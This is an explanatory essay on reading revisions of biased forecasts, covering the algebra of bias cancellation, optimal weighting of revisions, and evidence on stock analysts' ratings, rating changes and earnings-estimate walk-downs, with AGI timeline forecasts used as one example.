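# What the revisions of a biased forecaster reveal

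## Why a change can be informative when the estimate is not

A forecaster is biased when their forecasts miss in the same direction on average. Stock analysts rate too many shares "buy", project managers miss the dates they promise, and critics accuse the heads of AI companies of expecting human-level AI too soon. Most readers discount or ignore such people, but a change in a biased forecast can deserve attention even when the forecast does not, because subtracting the old forecast from the new one removes any error the two share. The same arithmetic applies to any forecaster, though how useful the result is depends on the source.

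Suppose a forecaster always names dates three years too early. One year she says a project will finish in 2030, and the next year she says 2028. Correcting for her bias gives 2033 and 2031. Both of her dates are wrong, but the two-year change between them is the same before and after the correction. It would also be the same if she were always five years too early, so a reader can learn from the change without knowing the size of her bias.

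A forecast's *level* is its stated value at one moment, such as "2030". A *revision* is the change between two forecasts of the same event by the same source. *Bias* is the average gap between a source's forecasts and the outcomes, in a consistent direction. The *horizon* is the time between a forecast and the event it concerns. Forecasts of a single event or quantity made at different times are *fixed-event forecasts*, which many economic surveys collect. Rossi, Ganics and Sekhposyan explain in *From Fixed-Event to Fixed-Horizon Density Forecasts* that panelists forecast growth and inflation each quarter for the current calendar year and the next, so the horizon changes with every round.

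### What subtraction removes

Write H for the source's honest estimate, meaning the figure she would expect on average given everything she knows. It may be a poor estimate; "honest" means only that it is what she privately thinks. What she reports, F, is

F = a × H + b + n

where a is a scale factor, b is a bias that she adds, and n is *noise*, the variation in her statements that reflects neither news nor a steady bias (rounding, mood, a loose answer in an interview). Subtract the first report from the second and the result is

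F₂ − F₁ = a × (H₂ − H₁) + (b₂ − b₁) + (n₂ − n₁)

In the opening case, the scale factor is one and the bias is constant, so b₂ − b₁ is zero and the revision equals the honest change plus some noise. Under three other kinds of bias, the revision is a worse guide to the honest change.

Subtracting one forecast from the next shrinks a proportional bias but does not remove it. Suppose a source always states half the wait she privately expects. At the start of 2025 she privately expects the event in 2035, ten years off, and says 2030. During the year, news brings her private date forward to 2031. At the start of 2026 that is five years off, so she says two and a half years, or mid-2028. Her private date has moved by four years and her public one by a year and a half. Halving accounts for two years of the difference, and the calendar accounts for the other half-year. With no news, her private date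 of 2035 would have been nine years off in 2026, and she would have said mid-2030. Each passing year makes her public date half a year later, with or without news. A reader who knows the factor can recover her private dates by doubling each stated wait. Without it, a reader will usually get the direction of the change right but its size wrong.

Bias can also drift, most commonly by shrinking as the event approaches. Tian and Goodwin (2018), in *An Unobserved Component Modeling Approach to Evaluate Multi-horizon Forecasts*, studied forecasts of Melbourne's daily maximum temperature over 2,159 days. Forecasts made fourteen days ahead averaged 20.53°C and those made one day ahead averaged 20.99°C, while the observed average was 21.11°C. The forecast for a given day therefore rose by almost half a degree on average, and a reader could have predicted that rise. The predictable part of a revision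 is its *expected drift*, and the rest is the *unexpected revision*.

The difference between a revision and an unexpected revision matters most when a forecast doesn't change. If a builder has pushed back his completion date by six months in each of the past five years, we would expect him to do so again this year. If he leaves the date unchanged, that is good news, because the date is six months earlier than we expected.

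The last kind of bias responds to incentives, so a change in incentives can look just like a response to new information. A founder who is raising money has a reason to name an early date. Once he has raised it and customers start to hold him to his word, he has a reason to name a later one. If his private date stays at 2033 but he shades it by one year instead of three, his public date moves from 2030 to 2032. A reader can't distinguish this from a real delay using the two statements alone, and has to look at what the source stood to gain by moving the date and when. A revision that goes against the source's interests is therefore easier to believe.

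### How much weight a revision deserves

Suppose that the scale factor is one and that the reader has already taken out any expected drift, so that each remaining part of the revision averages zero. The reader sees the revision R and wants to know the honest change inside it. A sensible guess is some fraction w of R. If the honest change, the change in bias and the noise are independent of one another, the average squared error of that guess is

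(1 − w)² × V_H + w² × (V_b + 2V_n)

V_H is the variance of honest changes, V_b the variance of changes in bias, and V_n the variance of the noise in a single report. The noise counts twice because each of the two reports brings its own. Raising w lets the reader catch more of the honest change (the first term falls) but also lets in more rubbish (the second term rises). Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

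w = V_H / (V_H + V_b + 2V_n)

In words, the weight is the share of the revision's variance that comes from honest changes of mind.

If honest changes have a standard deviation of 1 year, changes in bias 0.5 years and the noise in each forecast 0.5 years, the weight is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.5) = 0.57. A two-year revision then suggests an honest change of about fourteen months. The error in estimating the honest change has a standard deviation of 1 year for someone who ignores the revision, 0.87 years for someone who takes it at face value, and 0.65 years for someone who uses the weight. Taking the revision at face value is therefore better than ignoring it, though not by a lot.

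The result is quite sensitive to the noise. If the noise doubles to 1 year, the weight drops to 0.31 and the naive reader does worse than the dismissive one, with an error of 1.5 years.

If honest changes and changes in bias both accumulate independently from year to year, a reader with a long record of statements learns more from comparing distant ones than neighbouring ones. Over four years, the variances of both kinds of change are four times as large, while the noise still counts only twice, once for each statement, so the weight rises from 0.57 to 0.73. In this example, the drifting bias keeps the weight below 0.8 however far apart the statements are.

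Independence is probably the weakest of these assumptions, because a manager may shade the date more when a project is running late. If the correlation between honest changes and changes in bias were −0.5, the best weight would barely change, to 0.60, but the reader's remaining error would grow from 0.65 to 0.74 years because the shading would hide part of the slip.

Where one source has forecast many events, a researcher can estimate these variances. Tian and Goodwin split the average squared revision into the same parts: the squared change in bias, the variance of newly arrived information, and two noise variances, one from each forecast. In their Melbourne data, new information made up more than 90% of the average squared revision within a week of the day being forecast, which corresponds to a weight above 0.9. At horizons longer than eight days, noise made up most of it. They attribute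 the difference to the fact that Australia's weather bureau does not publish maximum temperature forecasts more than seven days ahead, so the longer forecasts relied on statistical models and historical averages.

Their data also show that a source who starts making larger revisions has not necessarily started making better ones. In May 2012 American forecasters upgraded a weather model that fed into the Melbourne predictions. Afterwards the average squared revision at long horizons was about four times as large. The revisions contained more information than before, but also more noise, and they were still mostly noise.

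### When correcting the level works better

Subtracting one forecast from another doubles the variance of the noise, but a reader who knows the size of the bias can correct a single forecast instead. If the source is always three years early, adding three years to "2028" gives 2031, with a noise standard deviation of half a year in the example above. The noise in the revision has a standard deviation of about 0.7 years, before counting any change in the bias. The corrected forecast also gives a date, which is what most people want, whereas the revision gives only how far the date has moved. A reader who has corrected both forecasts can still subtract them to get the revision.

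Whether the revision is more informative than the level depends on how well the reader knows the bias. Let s be the standard deviation of the reader's uncertainty about it. The corrected level then has an error variance of s² + V_n, and the revision has an error variance of V_b + 2V_n, so the revision's is smaller when s² is larger than V_b + V_n. With the numbers above, that means s greater than about 0.7 years. s may be small for a source with hundreds of past forecasts that have since come due, but it is large for someone predicting a technology that has never existed, because there are no outcomes from which to estimate the bias.

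Even a long record may not be enough to correct a forecaster's bias. In *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, Croushore (2026) tried to correct the one-year inflation forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, an American survey that dates from 1968. For each quarter, he estimated the average error over the previous five or ten years and added it to the new forecast. This made the forecasts worse. When he used the latest data available at each date, the typical error (the root mean squared error) rose by about 12% with the five-year window and 21% with the ten-year one.

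The bias was hard to correct because it came and went. From 1971 to 2022 the forecasts had no detectable bias on average, because periods when they were too high offset periods when they were too low. By the time an outsider had measured a bias, the forecasters had often corrected it themselves. Halving the correction always helped, and applying it only when a statistical test detected bias helped in most cases. The best combination cut the typical error by about 6%, but none of the improvements was statistically significant.

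In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, Eva and Winkler (2023) similarly found that correcting for most of the biases measured in macroeconomic surveys would not have improved forecasts at the time. The main exception was the average bias in interest rate forecasts, which was steady enough to be useful.

An unstable bias distorts revisions, since b₂ − b₁ is then no longer zero, but it distorts levels more. A bias that lasts several years and then reverses will largely cancel between one quarter's forecast and the next. It distorts only comparisons between forecasts on either side of the reversal, while a correction based on the old average stays wrong until the average catches up. This favors comparing statements made close together, contrary to the earlier argument for comparing distant ones. The better choice depends on whether noise or wandering bias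 is the larger problem for the source.

### Why honest revisions average zero

If a forecaster is honest and uses all the information she has, her estimate has no expected drift for a reader to subtract. Suppose she expects an event in 2032, but also expects that by next year her estimate will be 2034. Then she already has reason to think 2032 is too early, and she should say 2034 today. The average estimate she expects to hold in the future must equal the one she holds now. The same rule holds for probabilities. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states that the expected value of a belief after seeing the evidence must equal the belief beforehand. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

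By this rule, a source whose revisions don't average zero over many events is revising in a predictable direction. Economists also check whether one revision predicts the next, following tests William Nordhaus proposed in 1987. In an efficient series, the correlation between successive revisions is zero. Chang, de Bruijn and colleagues (2013) note that studies of economic forecasts often find correlations that differ from zero, some positive and some negative. A positive correlation is usually read as *smoothing*, which means moving a forecast in several small steps after news that justified one large step, and a negative one as overreaction.

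Neither pattern proves that the forecaster is irrational. *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turen, 2024) documents that professional inflation forecasters revise infrequently but by large amounts. A model in which every revision carries a fixed cost, and in which forecasters also care about where they stand relative to others, reproduces this pattern without any psychological bias. Such a forecaster may leave a forecast unchanged only because the news so far has not justified a revision, and the first revision after a long gap may reflect several quarters of news.

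The rule is also easy to over-apply. It requires future revisions to average zero, but upward and downward revisions need not be equally likely. In an essay on how worry about AI risk ought to change over time, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. Her confidence will almost certainly rise to 100%, but she cannot raise it in advance because there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero. The very likely gain of one point balances the unlikely loss of ninety-nine.

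Such lopsided possibilities are common. Anyone who leans towards an outcome should expect the next piece of evidence to favour it more often than not, and so should expect to move the estimate a little further the same way. Deadlines produce this effect automatically, because the chance that something happens before a fixed date falls slightly on most uneventful days and jumps on a few others. A steady run of small moves in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is bad.

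A forecaster can even be fairly sure that her estimate of an unlikely outcome will rise. In another of Carlsmith's examples, which he credits to Katja Grace, a person in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead and thinks it would have a 10% chance of being deadly. Her risk of dying is 8%. A mile on, she will learn whether the waterfall exists. She can be 80% sure that her estimate will rise to 10%, while still expecting to live. Under the rule, a probability should never have more than a one-in-two chance of doubling, or more than a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold, because its average future value would then exceed its present one.

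Revisions to forecast dates are harder to interpret because people rarely state an average date. Suppose an engineer sees an 80% chance of finishing in 2030 and a 20% chance of a design flaw that would delay the work until 2040. Her average date is 2032. When the test results arrive, that average will move two years earlier with probability 0.8 or eight years later with probability 0.2, so its expected change is zero. But if someone asks her when the work will be done, she will probably give the most likely date, 2030. That date has an 80% chance of staying the same and a 20% chance of slipping by ten years, so it slips by two years on average, even though she is honest. The same thing happens if she reports the median. Most projects can overrun by far more than they can finish early, so an honest source's dates would also slip somewhat. A reader should know which figure the source is reporting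 before calling the slippage bias.

Hindsight misleads in a different way. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, consider someone who watches two coin tosses and tracks the chance of two heads. If both land heads, her belief goes from 25% to 50% to 100%. Each belief was correct given the tosses she had seen, but an observer looking back may wonder why she was so slow. In the cases where an event happened, honest beliefs will have climbed towards it.

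Augenblick and Rabin also show that a single series of forecasts can establish little. They can bound how much an honest person should change her mind about a probability, because probabilities run from 0 to 1, but bounding changes in an expected value, such as a date, also requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. A date that swings from 2030 to 2045 and back could come from an honest person with very wide uncertainty. Judging a source's habits therefore requires either dates for many events or a forecaster who states ranges.

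### Turning horizons into dates

The subtraction above works only if both statements give calendar dates. People often give a distance instead ("five years away"), and comparing two distances directly is misleading because they are measured from different starting dates. Adding the stated distance to the date on which the person spoke gives a calendar date. Three imaginary speakers illustrate this.

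| Speaker | In January 2020 | In January 2023 | Calendar dates | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "ten years away" | "seven years away" | 2030, then 2030 | none |
| B | "five years away" | "five years away" | 2025, then 2028 | three years later |
| C | "ten years away" | "five years away" | 2030, then 2028 | two years earlier |

Speaker A sounds more optimistic in 2023 but has not changed her mind, while Speaker B sounds consistent but has put the event off by three years. B's forecast is a *rolling horizon*, meaning that its stated distance stays the same as time passes. Its *slip rate*, the number of years the predicted date moves back for each year that passes, is one. The source who halved every wait had a slip rate of one half when there was no news.

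A perfect rolling horizon is the limiting case of a proportional bias. The scale factor is zero, so the honest estimate drops out of the formula and the stated wait is always b. Changes in the calendar date B predicts then give no information about what B thinks. A break in the pattern, such as B one day saying "three years", would be worth noticing, but the reader would still have to ask whether B had learned something or only had a new reason to sound confident.

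The conversion to a date should start from the day the person spoke, which for a quotation in a book or a long article may be many months before publication. A range should be converted at both ends, so "three to five years", said in the middle of 2026, becomes mid-2029 to mid-2031. The early end of one range should then be compared with the early end of another. If a speaker says "five years" for anything between four and six, rounding alone adds noise with a standard deviation of almost 0.6 years to each statement, slightly more than all the noise in the worked example.

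Finally, both statements have to concern the same event and the same degree of likelihood. "As early as 2027" and "probably by 2030" can express the same unchanged opinion, so subtracting one date from the other can suggest a three-year revision that never happened. The event can also change. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but speakers define it differently, and one speaker's definition may change over time. When the head of an AI company moves a date for AGI, the first thing to check is whether they still define it the same way.

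## Stock recommendations: ratings compared with rating changes

Finance researchers have studied for decades whether a biased source's changes of opinion are more informative than its standing opinion, because stock analysts supply so much data on the question. These are called sell-side analysts because their firms sell shares and trading services to investors. Each analyst follows a handful of companies and rates every one, usually on a five-step scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell". A rating has no fixed end date, but brokers define it as a forecast. "Buy" means that the analyst expects the price to rise over the next year or so, and "sell" that she expects it to fall. A rating change is therefore a coarse revision of a forecast, and the share's later price gives some indication of whether the change contained new information.

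### Why analysts lean towards "buy"

Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2010), in *Ratings Changes, Ratings Levels, and the Predictive Value of Analysts’ Recommendations*, collected 1,002,618 ratings from 1986 to 2006. Of these, 53.8% were "buy" or "strong buy" and 9.8% were "sell" or "strong sell".

Analysts have several reasons to prefer a "buy". Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, include trading commissions among them. Any client can act on a "buy", whereas a "sell" mostly interests people who already own the share, because most investors find it hard to bet on a fall. Company managers also complain to analysts about low ratings and sometimes stop talking to those who issue them. The pressure is greatest when the analyst's employer is also an investment bank that sells new shares for the company she rates. Banks generally regard favourable ratings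 as necessary to win such work, and analysts' pay has depended on helping to win it. Some favourable ratings may be sincere, though, because outside the largest companies analysts mostly choose which shares to follow, and they tend to choose ones they like.

The lean was there every year, but its size varied. Howe, Unlu and Yan (2009), in *The Predictive Content of Aggregate Analyst Recommendations*, scored 355,034 ratings from 1994 to 2006 on a scale where 3 is "hold" and 5 is "strong buy". The yearly average rose from 3.75 in 1994 to 4.01 in 2000 and fell to 3.47 in 2003. They link the pattern to the stock market's cycle and, on the way down, to the attention that the press and regulators were paying to analysts. Someone who had worked out the right correction for a rating in 2000 would have been about half a notch out by 2003. Someone reading rating changes had less to worry about. The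 average never moved by more than 0.27 of a notch from one year to the next, while the smallest possible change in a rating is a full notch. (An average can hide bigger shifts at individual brokers.)

Some rating changes in those years reflected no change of opinion. In September 2002 a new industry rule made each broker publish its percentages of buys, holds and sells, and many brokers moved from a five-step scale to a three-step one. Studies of the period usually exclude the rating changes caused by this switch.

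### The dispute over levels and changes

The best-known comparison of ratings with rating changes is *Analyzing the Analysts*, by Jegadeesh, Kim, Krische and Lee (2004). They averaged the outstanding ratings on each American company every quarter from 1985 to 1998 to get a consensus level and its change since the previous quarter. They then measured the share's return over the next six months, controlling for twelve other variables that might predict it, including past price rises, trading volume, company size, sales growth and share price relative to profits.

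The level of the consensus rating predicted returns poorly. Analysts tended to recommend fast-growing, expensive, heavily traded shares whose prices had been rising. Higher ratings preceded better returns only among shares that the other variables already favoured, such as cheap ones with rising prices. Among shares with unfavourable characteristics, higher ratings preceded worse returns. The quarterly change in the consensus, however, predicted returns even after controlling for all twelve variables. The researchers suggest that the change is less affected by analysts' taste for growth companies. Like any steady bias, that taste largely drops out of the change, even if its size differs from company to company, whereas such differences would distort a comparison of levels across companies.

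Barber and colleagues doubted the design because sorting shares once a quarter and then holding them for six months means acting on many ratings weeks late, and earlier research had found that a delay of a few weeks reduces returns. They instead added a share to a portfolio at the close of trading on the day of the rating and removed it when the analyst issued a new rating or dropped the company. They deliberately left out the first day's price jump, since many small investors hear of a rating late. They calculated each portfolio's abnormal return by subtracting the return expected given the overall market, company size, the share price relative to the company's book value, and momentum (the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well). They report abnormal returns in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, per day.

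Taken separately, ratings and rating changes both predicted returns. Strong buys earned 1.0 basis point a day and strong sells lost 2.4, a gap of 3.4. Upgrades earned 1.9 and downgrades lost 1.0, a gap of 2.9, or roughly 7% a year. The gap between ratings is a little larger, but more of it comes from the rare sells than from the common buys, as strong buys beat holds by only 1.3. It is also less certain, at less than six times its standard error, compared with thirteen times for the gap between upgrades and downgrades.

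They then separated the two effects by comparing shares with the same rating that had reached it from different directions. The table gives the abnormal return in basis points per day.

| New rating | After an upgrade | First issued or repeated | After a downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | 2.0 | 0.7 | – |
| Buy | 2.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Hold | 0.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Sell | −1.0 | −1.6 | −3.6 |
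| Strong sell | – | −2.3 | −2.7 |

Within each row, returns fall from left to right, so the direction of the change mattered for shares with the same rating. Within each column they mostly fall from top to bottom, so the rating mattered too. Upgrades to "buy" beat downgrades to "buy" by 2.7 basis points a day, or about 7% a year. Upgrades to "sell" are too rare for their figure to mean much.

The brokers' own definitions cannot account for this, because a "buy" is supposed to mean the same thing whatever the previous rating was. Barber and colleagues conclude that analysts do not strictly follow the definitions, and the "hold" row suggests how they depart from them. By the paper's counts, analysts who downgraded a share from "buy" or "strong buy" moved it to "hold" about eleven times as often as to "sell" or "strong sell". Many of those holds were probably a polite way of saying "sell", and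 the shares underperformed the benchmark. A "hold" that replaced a "sell" had no such meaning, and those shares did slightly better than the benchmark, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Buying shares rated "buy" or "strong buy" and betting against those rated "sell" or "strong sell" would have turned $1 at the start of 1986 into a little over $7 by the end of 2006. Buying every upgraded share and betting against every downgraded one would have produced about the same amount. Combining the two, by following only two-notch upgrades to a buy rating and two-notch downgrades to a sell rating, would have turned $1 into more than $24, a return of about 16% a year instead of 10%. These figures are before trading costs, which would have been considerable for portfolios that changed daily.

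This does not quite refute the earlier study. Barber and colleagues repeated their comparison within groups of shares with similar price and earnings momentum, and buys still beat sells in every group, by 2.0 to 3.9 basis points a day. But their index used four measures of momentum, and the adjustment for size and book value covers only some of the rest of the twelve. A quarterly delay should also hurt rating changes at least as much as ratings, since the news in a change goes stale faster, yet the changes remained informative. The value of the level seems to depend more on the market and the method. The CFA Institute (2020) describes a study by Azevedo and Müller in which the consensus level predicted returns in other developed markets, with the United States as the exception. The study covered two severe bear markets, which may also explain part of the difference. Both American studies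 found that rating changes were informative.

### Unwelcome advice

An analyst under pressure to say "buy" has more to lose by saying "sell", so a "sell" ought to be more believable. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) formalised this kind of reasoning in a model of a rational decision maker who relies on imperfect advisers. Under reasonable conditions, she does best to consult advisers who lean towards what she already favours. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the argument to foreign policy. When an adviser who usually supports a policy opposes it, the leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser could not have given.

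Suppose that half of all shares are good and half are poor, and that a neutral analyst judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If she rates a share "sell", the chance that it is good falls from 50% to 20%. A second analyst leans towards "buy". She rates 20% of the poor shares and 1% of the good ones "sell", and the rest "buy", so roughly one in ten of her ratings is a "sell", much as in the real data. Her "buy" raises the chance that a share is good only slightly, to 55%, while her "sell" lowers it to 5%.

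In general, a "sell" multiplies the odds that a share is poor by

P("sell" given a poor share) / P("sell" given a good share)

This ratio is 4 for the neutral analyst and 20 for the biased one. The biased analyst's ratio is higher because her reluctance to say "sell" removed 95% of the mistaken warnings (from 20% of good shares to 1%) but only 75% of the justified ones (from 80% of poor shares to 20%). If it had removed 75% of both, leaving 5% and 20%, the ratio would still be 4 and her "sell" would be no more informative than the neutral analyst's. The theory therefore holds only if analysts overcome their reluctance mainly when the case against a share is strong. That seems plausible, but it does not follow from the existence of a bias.

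Early evidence fitted the theory well. Womack (1996), in *Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?*, studied new buy and sell recommendations at major American brokers. Prices moved sharply when the recommendations came out and then kept moving in the same direction. This drift averaged 2.4% after a "buy" and soon ended, but averaged −9.1% after a "sell" and lasted six months. Some of the difference may arise because it is difficult to bet against a share, which would slow a price fall even if the "sell" contained no more information than the "buy".

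Later data suggest that the asymmetry comes from sell ratings rather than from downgrades in general. In the figures from Barber and colleagues, upgrades did 1.4 basis points a day better than ratings that analysts issued for the first time or repeated, and downgrades did 1.5 worse, nearly the same gap. Downgrades were also more common than upgrades, at 20.4% of all ratings against 17.6%. More than half of them ended at "hold" and about a fifth at "buy", and an analyst risks little by moving a company from "strong buy" to "buy". The downgrades that might lose her access or business are those to "sell", and those shares had the worst returns in the table. Larger downgrades also preceded larger losses (0.7 basis points a day for one notch, 1.6 for two and 4.4 for three), while larger upgrades did not reliably precede larger gains.

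The immediate price reaction to downgrades is no larger than the reaction to upgrades. Bradley, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Are analysts' recommendations informative?*, measured both for 537 companies on the New York Stock Exchange from 2002 to 2007. Prices rose by 1.41% on average after upgrades and fell by 1.14% after downgrades.

A negative rating can also serve the analyst's interest. In *The drivers and profitability of sell-side analysts’ recommendation revisions’ tails*, a master's thesis that extends earlier work on rating changes, Vela Mata (2024) cites a finding by Pohl and Pursiainen that a company's membership of a stock index affects the careers of the analysts who cover it. Analysts are strategically negative about companies just above the cut-off around the time the index provider sets the weights. A reader who knew only that analysts usually lean towards optimism would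 take those low ratings as reluctant but honest.

### Which investors allow for the lean

To test whether investors correct for the bias, Malmendier and Shanthikumar matched ratings with trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002. They used trade size to separate large investors, such as pension funds, from small ones.

Large investors treated ratings as about one notch lower than stated. They did not buy unusually heavily after a "buy", and they sold after a "hold". They bought after a "strong buy" only when the analyst was unaffiliated, meaning that her employer had not sold shares for the company. Small investors bought after a "buy", did nothing unusual after a "hold", and made no distinction between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. Following ratings literally in this way lost money relative to the market.

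Small investors failed to discount ratings in general, even though only about one in twenty was negative. They might not have known which analysts had a conflict of interest, but that would not explain this failure. They also ignored an easy clue by giving no extra credit to brokers that never do underwriting, whose ratings were the least biased. Competition among analysts did not help either, as affiliated analysts were more biased when more analysts covered the company.

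The blog Overcoming Bias turned the result into a guide for small investors, which subtracts one notch from an unaffiliated analyst's rating and two from an affiliated analyst's. This corrects the level fairly well when a reader knows only the rating. But it treats all holds alike, so investors who followed it would also have sold shares that an analyst had just upgraded from "sell" to "hold".

### Whether revisions only repeat the news

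Analysts may change their ratings in response to news that is already public. Suppose a company reports bad results, its share price falls, and an analyst downgrades the stock the same afternoon. In returns measured over a day or more, the fall appears to be a response to the downgrade, though the results caused it.

Altınkılıç and Hansen (2009), in *On the information role of stock recommendation revisions*, argue that revisions usually give investors little new information. Using prices from within the trading day, they found that the average reaction to a revision was about 0.03% in either direction, too small to matter. Analysts typically upgraded after good news and downgraded after bad news, and most of the price movement came before the revision. Such revisions are partly predictable from public information, and the predictable part gives investors no new information.

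Bradley and colleagues traced the missing price reaction to errors in the recorded times of ratings. The standard database often recorded daytime ratings late, by 2.4 hours on average in the 305 cases where they found an earlier time on a newswire, so a price that responded at once would seem to have moved before the rating was issued. In the half hour around these 305 revisions, returns were −0.07% for upgrades and −0.09% for downgrades using the database's times, but 1.83% and −2.10% using the newswire times. Newswires probably report the more striking revisions, and the search matched at most 27% of daytime revisions in any year, so the average revision no doubt moved prices by less. The explanation is still convincing, because both sets of figures come from the same revisions.

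They also looked for sudden price jumps, which occurred in 0.44% of all fifteen-minute intervals. After excluding cases where several kinds of news overlapped, they found jumps at 25% of revisions, 16% of earnings announcements and 10% of companies' own forecasts.

The timing problem does not fully answer the objection. Over a quarter of revisions came within a day of an earnings report or company forecast, and Bradley and colleagues note that Loh and Stulz (2011) found much smaller average reactions after removing revisions near company news. However, Rice Business, the business school of Rice University, summarises a 2015 study in which only 28% of revisions agreed with the corporate news they followed, while the rest were independent of the news or contradicted it. Barber and colleagues also found that both ratings and rating changes predicted the surprise in companies' later earnings,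 which they could not have done merely by persuading clients to buy.

How much information a revision adds also depends on who makes it. In *Speed and Expertise in Stock Picking*, Boulland, Ornthanalai and Womack (2016) sorted analysts by how often they had changed their ratings in the past. Fast analysts changed a rating about every six months and slow analysts about every twenty. Over the five months after a change, upgrades by slow analysts earned 1.93 percentage points more than upgrades by fast ones, and shares that slow analysts downgraded fell by 1.23 points more. Slow analysts were also more likely to change ratings before their colleagues and ahead of large price changes. These results are what one would expect if frequent revisers add more noise. An earlier study had found the opposite, but Boulland and colleagues point out that it counted only ratings revised within a year, which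 left out most of the slow analysts' ratings.

### Whether the effect has lasted

The profits from following rating changes have shrunk. Altınkılıç, Hansen and Ye (2016), in *Can analysts pick stocks for the long-run?*, found that the average drift after a revision was no longer distinguishable from zero in 2003–2010, which they link to cheaper and faster trading. *A Time-Series Bootstrapping Simulation Method to Distinguish Sell-Side Analysts’ Skill from Luck* reports no significant abnormal return to British upgrades or downgrades in any period between 1997 and 2013. Lee, Batten and colleagues (2024), in *Does Portfolio Momentum Beat Analyst Advice?*, compared American strategies after October 2000, when a new regulation stopped companies from giving analysts information in private. Buying recent winners beat portfolios built on either ratings or rating changes.

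Revisions can still be informative after the drift has vanished. Drift measures how slowly investors absorb a revision, and the immediate reaction is a better measure of what they learn from it. If everyone reads an upgrade and trades on it within a minute, the price adjusts at once and anyone who buys the next day is too late to profit from it. Similarly, Martineau, in *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift*, finds that share prices now reflect earnings surprises on the day of the announcement, yet earnings still matter to investors.

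The regulation of 2000 is harder to dismiss, because it may have reduced what analysts know. Vela Mata cites research by Gintschel and Markov, which found that analysts' output moved prices less after the regulation took effect.

The limited evidence on the most recent years is mixed and comes largely from student theses. Vela Mata used past data to predict which revisions would move prices most, then bought the upgraded shares and bet against the downgraded ones, with a one-day delay and a holding period of 21 trading days. The strategy earned an abnormal 26.5% a year from 1999 to 2013 and 18.8% from 2014 to 2021, with about three-fifths of the return coming in the first four days. Leaving out revisions near earnings reports, mergers and similar events did not weaken it. Almeida e Brito (2020), in *Allow me to follow you*, tested a strategy closer to that of Barber and colleagues and found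 that its abnormal return in 2010–2019 disappeared once each trade cost more than 0.04%. Laitala (2026), in *Stock Price Reactions to Analyst Consensus Recommendation Upgrades*, examined 520 cases in Finland from 2015 to 2025 in which the consensus rose to "buy". The gains came before the upgrade, with no significant return on the day or afterwards. However, a consensus changes only after enough individual analysts have changed their ratings, so it is bound to look late.

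Vela Mata reports a 2022 study by Batten and colleagues in which portfolios based on ratings earned no significant return over a recent ten-year period, which they attributed to greater optimism among analysts. Portfolios based on rating changes did better, but still worse than momentum.

Analysts may also tell their clients more in prose than in the rating. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) uses a language model to turn the text of analysts' reports into numbers, then predicts returns over the next twelve months from those numbers. The text predicted returns on data that the method had not seen, even after allowing for the rating changes that came with it. If an analyst keeps a share at "buy" but writes more about her worries, a record of upgrades and downgrades will miss her change of mind.

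## Earnings estimates that usually fall as the date approaches

The analysts who rate shares also forecast each company's earnings per share, which is its profit divided by its number of shares. These estimates are easier to check than ratings because the company eventually reports the figure. They are usually too high a year before the report and too low just before it.

FactSet, a financial data company, combines analysts' median earnings estimates for the companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American firms. Butters (2025), in *Are Industry Analysts Overestimating S&P 500 EPS For 2026?*, compared the estimates made at the start of each year from 2000 to 2024 with the final figures. The estimates were 6.2% too high on average, and too high in 17 of the 25 years. The count alone is only moderate evidence that analysts tend to overestimate, since 25 flips of a fair coin give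 at least 17 heads about one time in twenty.

Four years account for most of the average error. Estimates were 36% too high in 2001, 43% in 2008, 29% in 2009 and 27% in 2020, and without those years the average error drops to 0.9%. Butters thinks analysts could hardly have foreseen the September 11 attacks, the recession of 2008–09 or the pandemic lockdowns, which is fair, but shocks of some kind do recur, and these all lowered profits. Like the engineer who names her most likely completion date, an analyst who names the most likely profit leaves out the small chance of a slump, so her average error will be positive even if she is honest.

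This makes 6.2% a poor correction for any particular year. In early December 2025 the estimate for 2026 was $309.22. Butters calculated that the usual correction would lower it to $290.11, or to $306.34 excluding the four bad years. A year later the figure for 2026 was $367.07, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026), with the fourth quarter still to be reported. The uncorrected estimate was about 16% below that figure, and the usual correction would have put it about 21% below.

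The bias just before the results is much steadier. Over the past ten years, 76% of companies have reported earnings above analysts' final estimate for the quarter, and total earnings have exceeded the estimates by 7.4% on average (Butters, 2026, *Earnings Insight*). In 37 of 40 quarters, earnings grew faster than analysts had expected at the end of the quarter (Butters, 2026, January issue of *Earnings Insight*).

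### The walk-down

Over the past ten years, analysts have lowered their estimate for the current quarter by an average of 2.7% while the quarter was under way, according to Butters (2026), in *Analysts Made Largest Increases to Quarterly EPS Estimates for S&P 500 Companies*. If the estimate starts the quarter at 100, it falls to 97.3, and companies then report 7.4% more than that, or about 104.5. This calculation is rough because it multiplies averages. The estimate was already too low when the quarter began, so the cut moved it further from the result. Analysts who were only learning about the quarter would, on average, have raised it.

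Researchers call this pattern the walk-down. Managers give analysts guidance, meaning forecasts or hints about their own results, and analysts lower their estimates until the company can beat them. Over the past five years, shares of companies that beat the estimate rose by 1.0% on average around the report, while shares of those that missed fell by 3.0%. A miss probably moves prices more because investors expect most companies to beat. Since about 78% of companies do, the gains and losses roughly cancel out, as they should if share prices already account for the walk-down.

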